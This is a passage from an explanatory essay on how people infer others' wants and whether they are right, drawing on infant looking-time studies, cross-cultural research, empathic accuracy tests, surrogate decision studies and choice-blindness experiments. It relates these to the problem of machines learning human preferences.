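A machine's designers would have to build in any assumptions that children are born with, but they could perhaps teach it the ones that adults teach children. An assumption that children draw from their own experience of wanting things would be harder to pass on to a machine.

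### Expecting others to save effort

Infants can't say what they think someone wants, so researchers time how long they look. The researchers show an infant the same kind of event until she loses interest, then show her two new events. If she looks longer at one of them, they usually conclude that she didn't expect it.

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this method with an animated agent that had to get past an obstacle to reach its goal. Once the obstacle was gone, one-year-olds expected the agent to go straight to the goal. They may have had only a crude expectation that agents go around things in their way. *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* (Liu, 2020) describes experiments that tested whether younger infants have the more exact expectation that agents spend as little effort as they can.

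Twenty six-month-olds watched an agent leap over tall barriers, always just high enough to clear them. The agent then faced a lower barrier and jumped either as high as before or just high enough to clear it. The infants looked at the needlessly high jump for about 16 seconds on average and at the efficient one for about 11. They had already seen the high jump many times, so an interest in new movements would have produced the opposite result. A preference for high jumps doesn't explain the result either, because another 20 infants, who saw the same jumps with the barrier out of the agent's way, showed no consistent difference in looking time.

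Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021), in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, repeated the experiment over video calls with 27 infants aged 6 to 13 months. The infants looked for about 20 seconds at the high jump and 14 at the low one. In *Better Together*, a study of cooperation, 14-month-olds looked longer when an agent chose whichever of two ways to the same goal took more effort (10.3 seconds against 8.1).

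Ten-month-olds seem to infer what an agent prefers from how much effort it will make to reach each goal. In the first experiment of *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), infants watched a character jump a low barrier but refuse to jump a medium one to reach a yellow figure. To reach a blue figure, the character jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. Then both figures appeared with no barriers, and infants looked longer when the character went to the yellow figure, as if they had expected it to choose the blue one.

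Suppose the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to cross. The character's choices then imply that reaching yellow is worth between 1 and 2 to it, and reaching blue between 2 and 3. The character had reached each figure equally often, so counting its visits would not have revealed a preference. Five-year-olds made a similar inference about the puppet that gave up its crackers when they were on the tall box. The infant result also held when the researchers replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness or gaps of different widths. Liu reports that they also compared several computational models on these and earlier infant findings, and that only a model that combined physical effort and reward in one utility function accounted for all of them. Models that replaced effort with path length, or the value of a goal with how often the agent had chosen it, failed on some of the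 findings.

### What a longer look can show

A longer look could indicate surprise, interest, confusion or preference. The usual tasks rarely distinguish between these, according to *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), a review of the first decade of ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers who run the same infant experiment in many laboratories at once. The review also reports that infant measures tend to be unreliable for individuals, so an infant who looks longer at one event today may not do so next week. An average difference across 20 infants is therefore evidence about the group. It doesn't show that each infant makes the same assumption, which is what "shared" means for the adults judging Maya.

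Even if a longer look always meant surprise, it would show only what the infant expected the agent to do. An infant who reversed every sign, like an observer who thought that the puppet Ernie disliked snacks and enjoyed climbing, would be surprised by the same events and look at them for just as long.

An infant might also expect efficient movement without attributing any desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), from Gergely's group, illustrates this with the riddle about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a mental state. The paper argues that infants begin with the first kind of explanation, which needs only a goal, an obstacle and a principle of efficiency, and that children later build the second kind on top of it.

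The jumping experiments don't show that infants are born with a normative assumption, or even that they have one. People and animals mostly avoid needless effort, and an infant could learn this by watching them, just as she learns that dropped things fall. A machine trained to predict the next frame of a video could learn it too. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies only to the further inference from "jumps just high enough to reach blue" to "wants to reach blue".

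### Taking sides

Experiments that test whom an infant likes come closer to that further step. Suppose one character is struggling to do something, a second helps it and a third gets in its way. An infant who thinks the first character wants to succeed should see the second as kind. An infant who assumes that characters act against their desires would expect the same movements, but would think the first character dreads success and the third did it a favor. If infants like those who give others what they want, then which character they prefer could show which reading they use.

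In 2007 Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants who could not yet talk preferred helpers to hinderers. Others have had trouble replicating this result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone received detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), but 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. The ManyBabies consortium then ran a version in 37 laboratories, and the results, published as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), did not support the hypothesis either. McMillan and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the problem was the phenomenon, the scene the laboratories used, or something else, such as the effects of the pandemic.

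*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find the preference, using a different scene that involved a ball and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, since a reach gives only one all-or-nothing response per infant. If the preference exists, it is probably weaker than the first studies suggested. The failures to find it leave it uncertain whether infants in their first year have any settled view about which outcomes others want. They don't suggest that infants take others to want the opposite of what they do want, because then the infants would have preferred the hinderers.

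Evidence from slightly older children concerns mistakes as well as wants. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports three experiments with 118 toddlers aged 15 months. Chuey and colleagues describe the puppet show used, in which a bear repeatedly takes its favorite toy from one of two boxes while two rabbits watch. Someone then switches the contents of the boxes. When the bear comes back, one rabbit opens the box that now holds the toy, and the other opens the box where the toy used to be.

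When the rabbits had seen the switch, 17 of 22 toddlers reached for the rabbit that opened the box with the toy. When the rabbits had been away during the switch, 19 of 24 reached for the other rabbit, which had opened the wrong box. A video-call version with another 48 toddlers found the same pattern, but weaker, with 58% and 57% of looking time spent on the corresponding rabbits. The toddlers appear to have judged the rabbits by what they were trying to do, and to have excused a failure that came from ignorance. If so, they could distinguish what someone wanted from a mistake before they could say much about either.

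The toddlers' choices could have a simpler explanation. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* lists several proposals for what infants might be doing in such experiments, including that they use a rule about behavior, such as "people go to where they last saw something". A rabbit that followed this rule would open the new box if it had seen the switch and the old box if it hadn't. Toddlers who just preferred rabbits that behaved as expected would have made the same choices without any concept of helping.

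The largest test of whether toddlers keep track of what others know is also discouraging. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), another ManyBabies project, measured where people looked just before an agent acted. The 703 adults looked differently depending on whether the agent knew something relevant. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, even though they were older than Woo's and ignorance should be easier to follow than a false belief. The researchers leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or only failed to show it in this task.

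In pilot studies for the same project, toddlers did look ahead to an agent's goal. Evidence that young children understand simple goals has generally held up better than evidence that they understand beliefs, but the age at which they understand goals is disputed. In one well-known finding, 11-month-olds expected a hand to keep reaching for the same object after that object had swapped places with another, but other studies found this only in older children (Ganglmayer, 2019). The finding that infants expect others to save effort rests on smaller studies, because none of the consortium's first four projects tested it.

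Two other expectations would affect how an infant saw someone like Maya. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, found that nine-month-olds expect an agent to keep pursuing its earlier goal even when new options appear. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* presents evidence that infants expect one person not to act on contrary goals. In one experiment, infants saw a scene that ended with either one person or two, and how long they looked at each ending depended on whether the earlier actions had served contrary goals. The effect was only just statistically significant.

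Weak-willed Maya acts on conflicting goals every week when she sets an alarm to go running and then switches it off to sleep. An observer with only the infants' expectations of efficiency, persistence and consistency could not describe her correctly. He might decide that she was choosy, or that two different people had used the alarm clock. Even on a generous reading, the infant studies are evidence only for assumptions about competent agents, so the idea of a weak will has to come from somewhere else.

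### Learning by acting

Tomer Ullman, who co-authored the 2017 experiments on effort, told Medical Xpress in *Ten-month-old infants determine the value of a goal from how hard someone works* (2017) that he did not know whether infants start with a blank slate, a rudimentary understanding of goals that they later build on, or the whole machinery in place. He hoped that studies of younger infants would help answer the question.

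One view, going back to Jean Piaget, is that infants learn to understand actions by performing them. They begin to understand other people's reaching at about the age when they learn to reach. Experimenters have given three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, Velcro-covered mittens that stick to toys. After two or three minutes of batting at toys with them, the infants treated other people's reaches as aimed at objects and constrained by barriers. *Shifting goals* starts from evidence that infants' own goal-directed actions affect how they understand other people's goals.

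To find out what infants learn from the mittens, Liu and her colleagues ran five experiments with 152 three-month-olds who had no mitten training. In one, infants watched a person reach over a barrier and touch an object, which lit up at once. After the barrier was gone, they looked longer when the person still reached in a curve than when she reached straight for the object. When the hand stopped just short of the object and the light came on half a second later, this difference disappeared. Liu concludes that infants have early concepts of cause, cost and goal, and that the mittens only help them see that reaching for an object can cause something to happen. She calls this an existence proof that infants can see an action as costly for others without having performed it themselves.

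These infants had still spent three months watching people reach for things, so the result is stronger evidence against learning by doing than against learning by watching. Like the other looking experiments, it concerns which movements infants expect.

Learning by acting, however, would be a real alternative to an inborn normative assumption. Unlike someone watching her, an infant who bats at a toy feels the wanting as well as the movement. If she assumes that others who move this way feel the same, she can infer that reaching goes with wanting rather than dread. She could not have learned from observation that others are like her in this respect, so the theorem still holds. But the assumption is very short, and most of the content comes from her own case. It also explains why observers agree, provided that they are in fact alike.

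### Learning from people who already attribute wants

Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith, in *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (2014), compare reading minds to reading print. They accept that infants have mechanisms that give them accurate expectations about behavior, but argue that explicit mind reading, in which people think and talk about what someone believes or wants, is a skill that each generation teaches the next, mostly through conversation. Literacy is widespread, feels effortless to adults and uses particular areas of the brain, even though everyone who can read had to learn how.

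This proposal fits the infant evidence fairly well. Infants expect others to move efficiently within months of birth, but children usually can't show that they understand false beliefs when asked directly until about age four. Woo mentions a similar delay in moral judgment. Adults usually give more weight to intentions than to outcomes, while young children often do the reverse when they answer in words.

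Deaf people who had little access to language as children can help test the role of conversation, because they have seen plenty of behavior but encountered very little talk about minds. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas, in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), studied users of a new sign language in Nicaragua. Adults who had grown up with an early form of the language used few signs for mental states and did poorly on a false-belief task that required little language. Decades of watching other people had apparently not been enough for them to understand false beliefs. Over the two years of the study, those whose language developed also improved on the task. The task tested only their understanding of beliefs, so they may still have been able to tell what others wanted.

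Twin studies can't settle how much of the shared assumptions is inborn, because they explain why some children do better than others on theory of mind tests, not why nearly everyone has certain abilities in common. People are born with two eyes, for example, but a twin study of the number of eyes would find almost no genetic influence, because differences are rare and most come from accidents.

A child can learn to attribute wants by trusting what adults tell her, and this doesn't contradict the theorem. When Maya switches off the alarm, the child's father says, "She wanted to go running, but she couldn't get up." After enough examples like this, the child can describe people her father has never met in the same way, but he supplied the normative assumption in her descriptions.

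He presumably learned it from his own parents, and they from theirs. This chain must start with something that nobody inferred from behavior. It could be an inborn tendency, or a habit of speech that one group of people happened to adopt and kept because it was useful. A mother who believed that crying babies were enjoying themselves might predict their crying perfectly, but her babies would starve. Because people act on the mental states they attribute to others, genetic or cultural selection can eliminate reversed readings that prediction alone can't rule out.

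However, selection favors survival and successful cooperation, which are not the same as giving people what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point about defining biases away by treating them as the best choices for an ancestral environment. They object that this would work only if people wanted more or less what evolution selected for, and they are sure that people don't.

The comparison with print is also limited, because a community decides what its written words mean but doesn't decide what Maya wants. A child who reads a word as everyone else does has read it correctly, but one who has learned the local way of describing Maya could still be wrong about her.

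### The same act in different cultures

If children learn much of this from adults, what they learn should differ between societies. Joan Miller (1984) compared how Americans and Indians explained the same kinds of behavior. Americans more often cited the person's character, while Indians more often cited the circumstances, such as people's roles and relationships. The difference was much larger among adults than among children. Miller attributed the difference to cultural conceptions of the person rather than to cognitive ability or the information people had.

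These explanations need not involve different wants, since an observer who says that Maya is lazy and one who says that she works late may both think she wanted to run. But the first should expect her to stay in bed on vacation too, while the second should expect her to get up. Seeing what Maya does on her next vacation could therefore settle much of this disagreement, unlike the one between the weak-willed and choosy readings. Part of what Miller found is a difference in where people first look for a cause, and experience could correct that first guess in any particular case.

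Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller for a different purpose, to show that an acceptable way of dividing behavior into wants and errors contains many contingent choices and so carries information about its maker's culture. They add that basic intuitions about rationality also vary between cultures. This is compatible with their argument from agreement if people in different places share most of their assumptions. But the more contingent choices there are, the less we can infer about people in general from the agreement between Maya's sister and her flatmate, since the two women probably grew up in the same culture.

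In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), Barrett and colleagues asked members of eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and of two Western communities to judge people who had done harm on purpose or by accident, and under various mitigating circumstances. People in every society took intent and circumstances into account to some degree, but the degree varied widely. Some judged accidental and deliberate harm almost alike.

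The stories made it clear whether the person had acted on purpose, so the variation is in how much participants thought that mattered. Someone may know that a neighbor took the wrong bag by mistake and still hold him responsible, perhaps because the owner has lost the bag either way. Young children who judge by outcomes may likewise understand more about intentions than their verdicts suggest. A machine that learned from such verdicts could easily confuse how much weight people give intentions with whether they recognize them. If it treated blame as a sign that people saw the harm as intended, it would conclude that people in some societies believed accidents hardly ever happened.

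### Communities that call other minds opaque

The most serious challenge to the idea of a universal theory of mind comes from anthropologists who work in the Pacific. In some communities there, people say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind or heart, and they decline to guess at each other's reasons. Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey drew attention to these statements in their 2008 introduction to a collection of papers on "the opacity of other minds". Taken literally, the statements would mean that whole societies do without the practice that Armstrong and Mindermann describe as routine.

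The usual reply is that people can have a rule against talking about minds and still be able to read them. In many places it is rude to comment on a stranger's weight, though everyone can see it. Telling a neighbor what he is thinking may intrude on him or claim authority over him, so a community might have good reason to discourage it. Such a rule would be pointless if nobody were ever tempted to break it. People who live together also have to anticipate one another, share work and notice when somebody is lying, and it is hard to see how they could do this without some idea of what the others want.

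This reply is convincing against the claim that people in these communities can't attribute wants, but it doesn't support as well the view that everyone attributes them in the same way. If Heyes and Frith are right that people acquire explicit mind reading through conversation, then children who rarely hear adults discuss motives should get less practice at it. They might be very good at anticipating what others will do but slower to explain it, or less inclined to separate a wrong act from the intention behind it. To test this, researchers would need tasks that don't require anyone to break the rule, such as asking where a person will look for something or what she needs help with.

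Refusing to guess might also be reasonable. Someone who says he can't know why Maya stays in bed is right that her behavior alone doesn't show the reason, and his answer fits Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem better than her sister's does.

### Which assumptions people have in common

The best candidates for universal assumptions are that people have goals, that they pursue them without needless effort, and that they will give up more for what they value more. Infants seem to have matching expectations about movement before anyone could have explained them, and nobody has described a society whose members can't recognize a simple goal. But the evidence from infants comes largely from a few wealthy countries, and where infants grow up can affect even a robust result. Using recordings in North American English, McMillan and colleagues found that infants in general preferred the high-pitched,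 melodic speech that adults often use with babies, but the preference was stronger in those growing up with North American English. The research consortium has members in more than 50 countries, but its reviewers still describe its cultural reach as limited.

People differ mostly in what they do after they recognize a goal. They differ in whether they attribute a failure to character or to circumstances, how far they think a good intention excuses a bad result, and whether they think it proper to speculate about motives at all. In the experiments on the true self, even liberals and conservatives within one country disagreed about which changes in a person express who she always was deep down.

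Interpreting Maya's behavior requires both kinds of assumptions. Observers anywhere would probably agree that on the mornings when she puts on her shoes and goes out, she is going for a run. Whether they see the other four mornings as failures depends on how much weight they give to a plan made the night before, to tiredness, and to the idea that a person should master herself. Children could learn how to weigh these at home, and a machine might be able to learn it from similar examples, but what it learned would depend heavily on which homes the examples came from.

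## Whether people are right about each other

Two observers can agree about Maya and both be wrong. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to check observers' judgments against something other than another observer's opinion. Most have used the person's own description of herself, and some have used her behavior.

### Guessing recorded thoughts

William Ickes, a social psychologist, developed the best-known test around 1990. Two people talk while a camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Then each watches again, stopping where the partner stopped, and guesses what the partner wrote. In another version, people who took no part in the conversation watch the recording and guess. Ickes calls the ability to guess correctly "empathic accuracy".

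Judges score each guess against the original entry. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues (2016) gave each guess 2 points if its content was essentially the same, 1 if it was similar and 0 if it was different. The final score is the percentage of available points. If Maya records five thoughts, her sister can earn 10 points. Her sister scores 20% if she gets one thought right, or comes close on two, and misses the rest.

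In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said that strangers average about 20% in a first conversation and close friends about 30%, and that married couples score the same as close friends or slightly higher. He put the baseline at about 5%, because people can get a few points from the general theme of the conversation and from stereotypes. Scores hardly ever exceed 60%. Strangers therefore score about four times the baseline but still miss most of what the other person reports.

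Friends seem to have an advantage in reading each other because of what they already know. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes a 1992 study by Stinson and Ickes in which male friends read each other better than male strangers did. The friends did better because they drew on knowledge from earlier interactions, not because they had more similar personalities or were more involved in the conversation. In a later study by Thomas and Fletcher, dating partners were more accurate than friends.

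But closeness may not help much during an argument. Hinnekens and colleagues asked 155 couples, who had been together for 12 years on average, to discuss a problem in their relationship for 11 minutes. The men scored 20% for guessing their partners' thoughts and 21% for guessing their feelings, and the women scored 19% and 22%. These scores are about the same as those Ickes reports for strangers, although the comparison is rough because the recording stopped every 90 seconds instead of at moments the partners chose. Hinnekens and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people become less accurate when an accurate guess would threaten the relationship.

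In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) found even lower scores, averaging 9%, when 326 White American students watched interviews with men who had grown up in the Middle East. Students did better if their guesses stayed closer to what the man was saying aloud. They also did better if their guesses fitted stereotypes of Middle Eastern men, although Hodges and Kezer had expected stereotypes to mislead them. The researchers suspect that the students held milder stereotypes than the ones the researchers had in mind.

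Some of the accuracy in these studies therefore comes from people knowing what kind of person they are watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* makes a similar point about an older test, in which people predicted how others would rate themselves. Someone who correctly believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident can predict a Harvard graduate's self-ratings well without considering him as an individual.

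People who share a false belief can agree just as much as people who share a true one. Ickes told Bye about a study in which married men, some of them abusive, watched a woman describe her marital problems to a therapist. The abusive men tended to believe that women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men. When the woman became distraught, they felt contempt for her and were much less accurate about her thoughts than the other men. Two of the abusive men might well have agreed about what she was thinking.

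Much of people's accuracy comes from listening. Hodges and Kezer describe two earlier studies in which people who only heard a recording did about as well as people who also saw it. People who saw the picture without intelligible words did worse, and even a transcript alone was more useful than silent video. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well anyone can infer thoughts from movement, and they depend on speakers mostly meaning what they say.

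Researchers have looked for people who are generally good at reading others, but the evidence for a stable individual skill is weak, according to Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds*. In *Reading Thoughts and Feelings in Other People*, Blanke and Riediger (2019) point out that researchers cannot use a single conversation to separate the guesser's ability from the partner's readability or from the relationship between them.

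A good score can also hide a consistent error. In some studies, people turn a dial to show how positive or negative they feel, observers turn a dial to show what they think the person feels, and researchers correlate the two. Suppose Maya's keenness to run on three mornings is 2, 4 and 6 out of 10, and her sister guesses 5, 7 and 9. The correlation is perfect, but every guess is 3 points too high. If Maya's keenness to stay in bed is always 6.5, and her sister knows this, her sister will expect her to prefer running on two of the three mornings, when in fact she prefers bed on all three. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* explains that a standard model for this problem separately measures how well guesses follow the truth and how far they are above or below it.

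### Asking instead of imagining

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments to test the common advice that to understand someone, you should put yourself in her shoes. They first described some of the tests to 336 people, and about two thirds predicted that taking the other person's perspective would make people more accurate.

The experiments covered a wide range of tasks, such as recognizing emotions from faces, telling real smiles from fake ones, detecting lies, and predicting which films or activities a partner would like. The experimenters told some participants to imagine being the other person, while others just did the task. Imagining made people less egocentric on some measures, but across all the experiments it made them slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations.

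Eyal and colleagues explain why being less egocentric doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Two people who are alike can predict each other quite well by assuming that they agree. Someone who tries not to assume this has to rely on something else, which may be less accurate.

The final experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever method they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about either half or all of the statements.

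Picking numbers at random would give about 2.9 exact answers out of 20. Predictors who used their own method got 4.9, and those who imagined their partner's day got 4.0. Those who asked their partner about half the statements averaged 7.4 and 6.4 in two groups, and those who asked about all 20 averaged 8.6. Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed, which is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen statements so that people's opinions on one were unrelated to their opinions on the others.

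An exact match is a demanding standard. On average, predictors who used their own method missed by about 1.5 points, while those who had asked about everything missed by 0.9. Predictors who had imagined their partner's day missed by 1.7 points, significantly worse on this measure than those who used their own method.

Predictors had little idea how well they had done. On average they thought they had got 13.7 answers exactly right, but they had got 6.2. Those who had just heard their partner's opinions were hardly more confident than those who had guessed. So if Maya's sister and flatmate are both sure about her, their confidence is very little evidence that they are right.

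Asking may also have changed people's opinions. Couples who had discussed every statement had more similar opinions afterward than couples who used their own method (correlations of 0.44 and 0.31). Eyal and colleagues suggest that the predictors' opinions may have shifted toward what their partners had just said. This could be a small case of mindshaping, in which people become easier to read because they influence each other.

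Asking did improve predictions, but only of an answer that the partner gave a few minutes later. Maya could tell the sister at breakfast that she wants to run, and say so again at lunch, whether she is weak-willed or choosy.

### Deciding for a patient

When a patient can no longer speak for herself, relatives often have to act as surrogates and say which treatment she would have chosen. Researchers can test surrogates' accuracy by giving them and patients who can still answer the same hypothetical cases. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a more recent review of cases involving cognitive impairment, reports a median agreement of 71%, with results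 ranging from 33% to 100%.

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over. Each rated how important 11 things, such as avoiding pain or choosing where to die, would be to their partner in the last six months of life. They also predicted their partner's answers to three questions about medical treatment. The share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, and they were more accurate than the others.

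These results are hard to compare with those from other tasks because the tasks are scored differently. The table shows each score next to the score expected from random guessing or, for recorded thoughts, Ickes's baseline.

| Task | Baseline | People's score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's recorded thoughts | about 5% | about 20% | Bye |
| A close friend's recorded thoughts | about 5% | about 30% | Bye |
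| A partner's exact opinion, seven options | 14% | 25% | Eyal and colleagues |
| The same, after asking about every statement | 14% | 43% | Eyal and colleagues |
| A partner's exact end-of-life priority, four options | 25% | 46% | Meier and colleagues |
| Whether a patient would accept a treatment | about 50% | 68% | Shalowitz and colleagues |

People beat the baseline on every task, often by a wide margin. But without asking, they were wrong more often than right on every task except the last, which offers only two main answers.

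Random guessing is also a low baseline. In the Swiss study, 94.6% of respondents wanted to forgo life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely to recover their mental capacity, 63.3% wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped in their current state of health, and 59.1% would accept reduced awareness to relieve unbearable symptoms. A stranger who knew only these percentages and always gave the more popular answer would average about $0.946 + 0.633 + 0.591 = 2.17$ correct answers out of three. The partners averaged 1.9, but some of them may have lost points by answering "don't know", so this doesn't prove that they knew less than the stranger. Still, most of what looks like knowledge of an individual could be knowledge of what people in general want.

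Relatives' mistakes also follow patterns. According to Meier and colleagues, surrogates often project their own preferences onto the patient and tend to choose more aggressive treatment than the patient would. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some errors come from differences in how people feel about risk. For example, a husband may know that his wife dreads both death and disability, but choose an operation she would have thought too dangerous.

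Surprisingly, talking about treatment beforehand doesn't reliably make surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement from earlier discussions, and Meier and colleagues describe later work with similar results. But the dementia review includes a study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with considerably higher accuracy, and another in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss her values. The opinion experiment may explain some of this inconsistency. Couples in it learned about exactly the statements they discussed, and a general conversation about not wanting to be a burden may not reveal whether someone would accept a feeding tube.

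### Checking against behavior

If researchers treat what Maya says about herself as the truth, they will count her sister as wrong whenever the two disagree, even if Maya is the one who is mistaken. Behavior is a fairer standard for such disagreements. In Oltmanns and Turkheimer's study of military recruits, for example, peers' judgments of a recruit predicted early discharge better than the recruit's self-judgment did.

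Personality researchers distinguish accuracy from consensus because strangers can agree just by sharing stereotypes, as in Kenny's model. In 1995, the psychologist David Funder proposed that judging a trait correctly requires four steps. The person must do something relevant to the trait and do it where the observer can see it, and the observer must notice it and interpret it correctly. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only $0.8^4$, or about 41%, of the time. Two observers who both misread a firm handshake as a sign of honesty will agree, even though both have failed at the last step.

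Simine Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, studied which traits people judge better in themselves and which traits other people judge better in them. She compared 165 people's ratings of themselves with ratings by friends and by strangers, and checked all three against laboratory tests and observed behavior. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of intelligence and creativity, traits people like to flatter themselves about. All three groups did about equally well on traits such as talkativeness, which are easy to see and which people are not very sensitive about.

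If the same pattern holds for wants and failings, Maya should know better than her sister how torn she feels at six in the morning, but her sister may know better whether Maya tends to keep her resolutions. People have reason to avoid describing themselves as "weak-willed", and "choosy" is an attractive alternative.

Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones (2010) combined studies of more than 44,000 people in *An Other Perspective on Personality*. They found that other people's ratings predicted academic and job performance better than self-ratings did. Researchers can also average ratings from several observers, which cancels out some of their individual errors but not the errors they share.

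These studies give the best evidence that people's knowledge of one another doesn't come only from what they tell each other. But they test only predictive accuracy, so they can't show whether an employee who misses deadlines is disorganized or doesn't care.

### Reasons that both get wrong

Researchers can test self-reports directly when they have arranged the cause of the behavior themselves. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) collected experiments of this kind in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

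In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the preference for the right-hand side belongs to the planner, since the shoppers had no reason to value one pair above another. But the shoppers attributed it to their reward function, saying they had chosen the better stockings. Anyone who watched them and listened to their reasons would probably have agreed.

Another experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, tested observers as well. Students read the file of a woman who had applied for a job at a crisis center. The researchers varied five details at random, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during an interview. The students rated her on several qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other students, who had not read the file, guessed how much such details would influence someone's opinion.

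The readers' reports matched the outsiders' guesses almost perfectly, but neither matched the actual effects of the details, except for ratings of intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers had used the same theories about what influences people as the outsiders, rather than looking inward and finding the causes of their opinions. Those theories were often wrong, but the common theory about intelligence was right, so both groups were right about those ratings.

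This is the clearest case in the literature of people agreeing without being accurate. Most studies have no measure of the truth apart from what people say, so a match between actor and observer looks like accuracy. Here the researchers had assigned the details at random and could measure their effects without asking anyone. If they had used self-reports as the standard, the outsiders would have scored almost 100%. Armstrong's proposal that people apply the same empathy module to themselves as to others predicts this pattern, but so would any theory on which both groups learned their explanations from the same culture.

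Critics objected to how Nisbett and Wilson drew their general conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that the experiments asked for something people could not have known. Each student read only one version of the file, so she could not compare her opinions with and without the spilled coffee. The researchers also compared individuals' reports with an average effect over a group, and some individuals may have been right about themselves. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people can report their thoughts quite well while doing a task, but that asking them later why they did something encourages speculation.

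People do better when they have experienced the same kind of cause many times. In a 1982 study by Wilson and two colleagues, students recorded their mood every day for five weeks, along with possible influences such as sleep and weather. They were moderately accurate about what affected their mood. However, strangers who guessed what affects a typical student's mood were about as accurate, so the students' five weeks of private experience seem to have added little to what people commonly believe about mood.

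More recent evidence is more favorable to self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) had people choose repeatedly between options that differed in several ways, then asked them how they had chosen. The participants' answers were largely accurate. People may therefore understand an ordinary choice between goods they have compared carefully, even though they overlook influences they don't expect to matter, such as an item's position.

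Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person usually knows what she is attending to, what she feels and what she plans to do. Their criticism therefore applies less to Ickes's method, because "I was worrying about the rent" reports a thought without explaining it. A statement such as "I stayed in bed because I was weak, but I really wanted to run" is riskier to trust. Maya can probably report that she felt some wish to run, but the rest is an explanation, which she may have got from the same source as her sister did.

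### Defending a choice nobody made

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On a few trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

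People detected at most 26% of these switches, even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. When they missed a switch, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Some gave reasons that could apply only to the face in their hand, such as liking its earrings when the face they had picked had none. People explained switched and genuine choices with similar detail, emotion and confidence. The researchers called the failure to notice a switch "choice blindness".

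The effect extends beyond faces to tastes, smells and moral opinions. In a supermarket, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The researchers secretly gave them the other one when they went to sample their choice again and explain it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey on moral questions and used a trick page to reverse two of the statements they had rated. When participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

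If Maya's flatmate comes in while someone is explaining why she prefers the face in the photograph she is holding, the flatmate may hear a sensible reason and agree that the speaker likes this face better. Self–other agreement is then complete, but both are wrong about which face she chose. The speaker's explanation may become true later, though, because giving it can help to produce the preference it describes. In later experiments by Johansson and colleagues, people who had accepted a switched photograph became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again.

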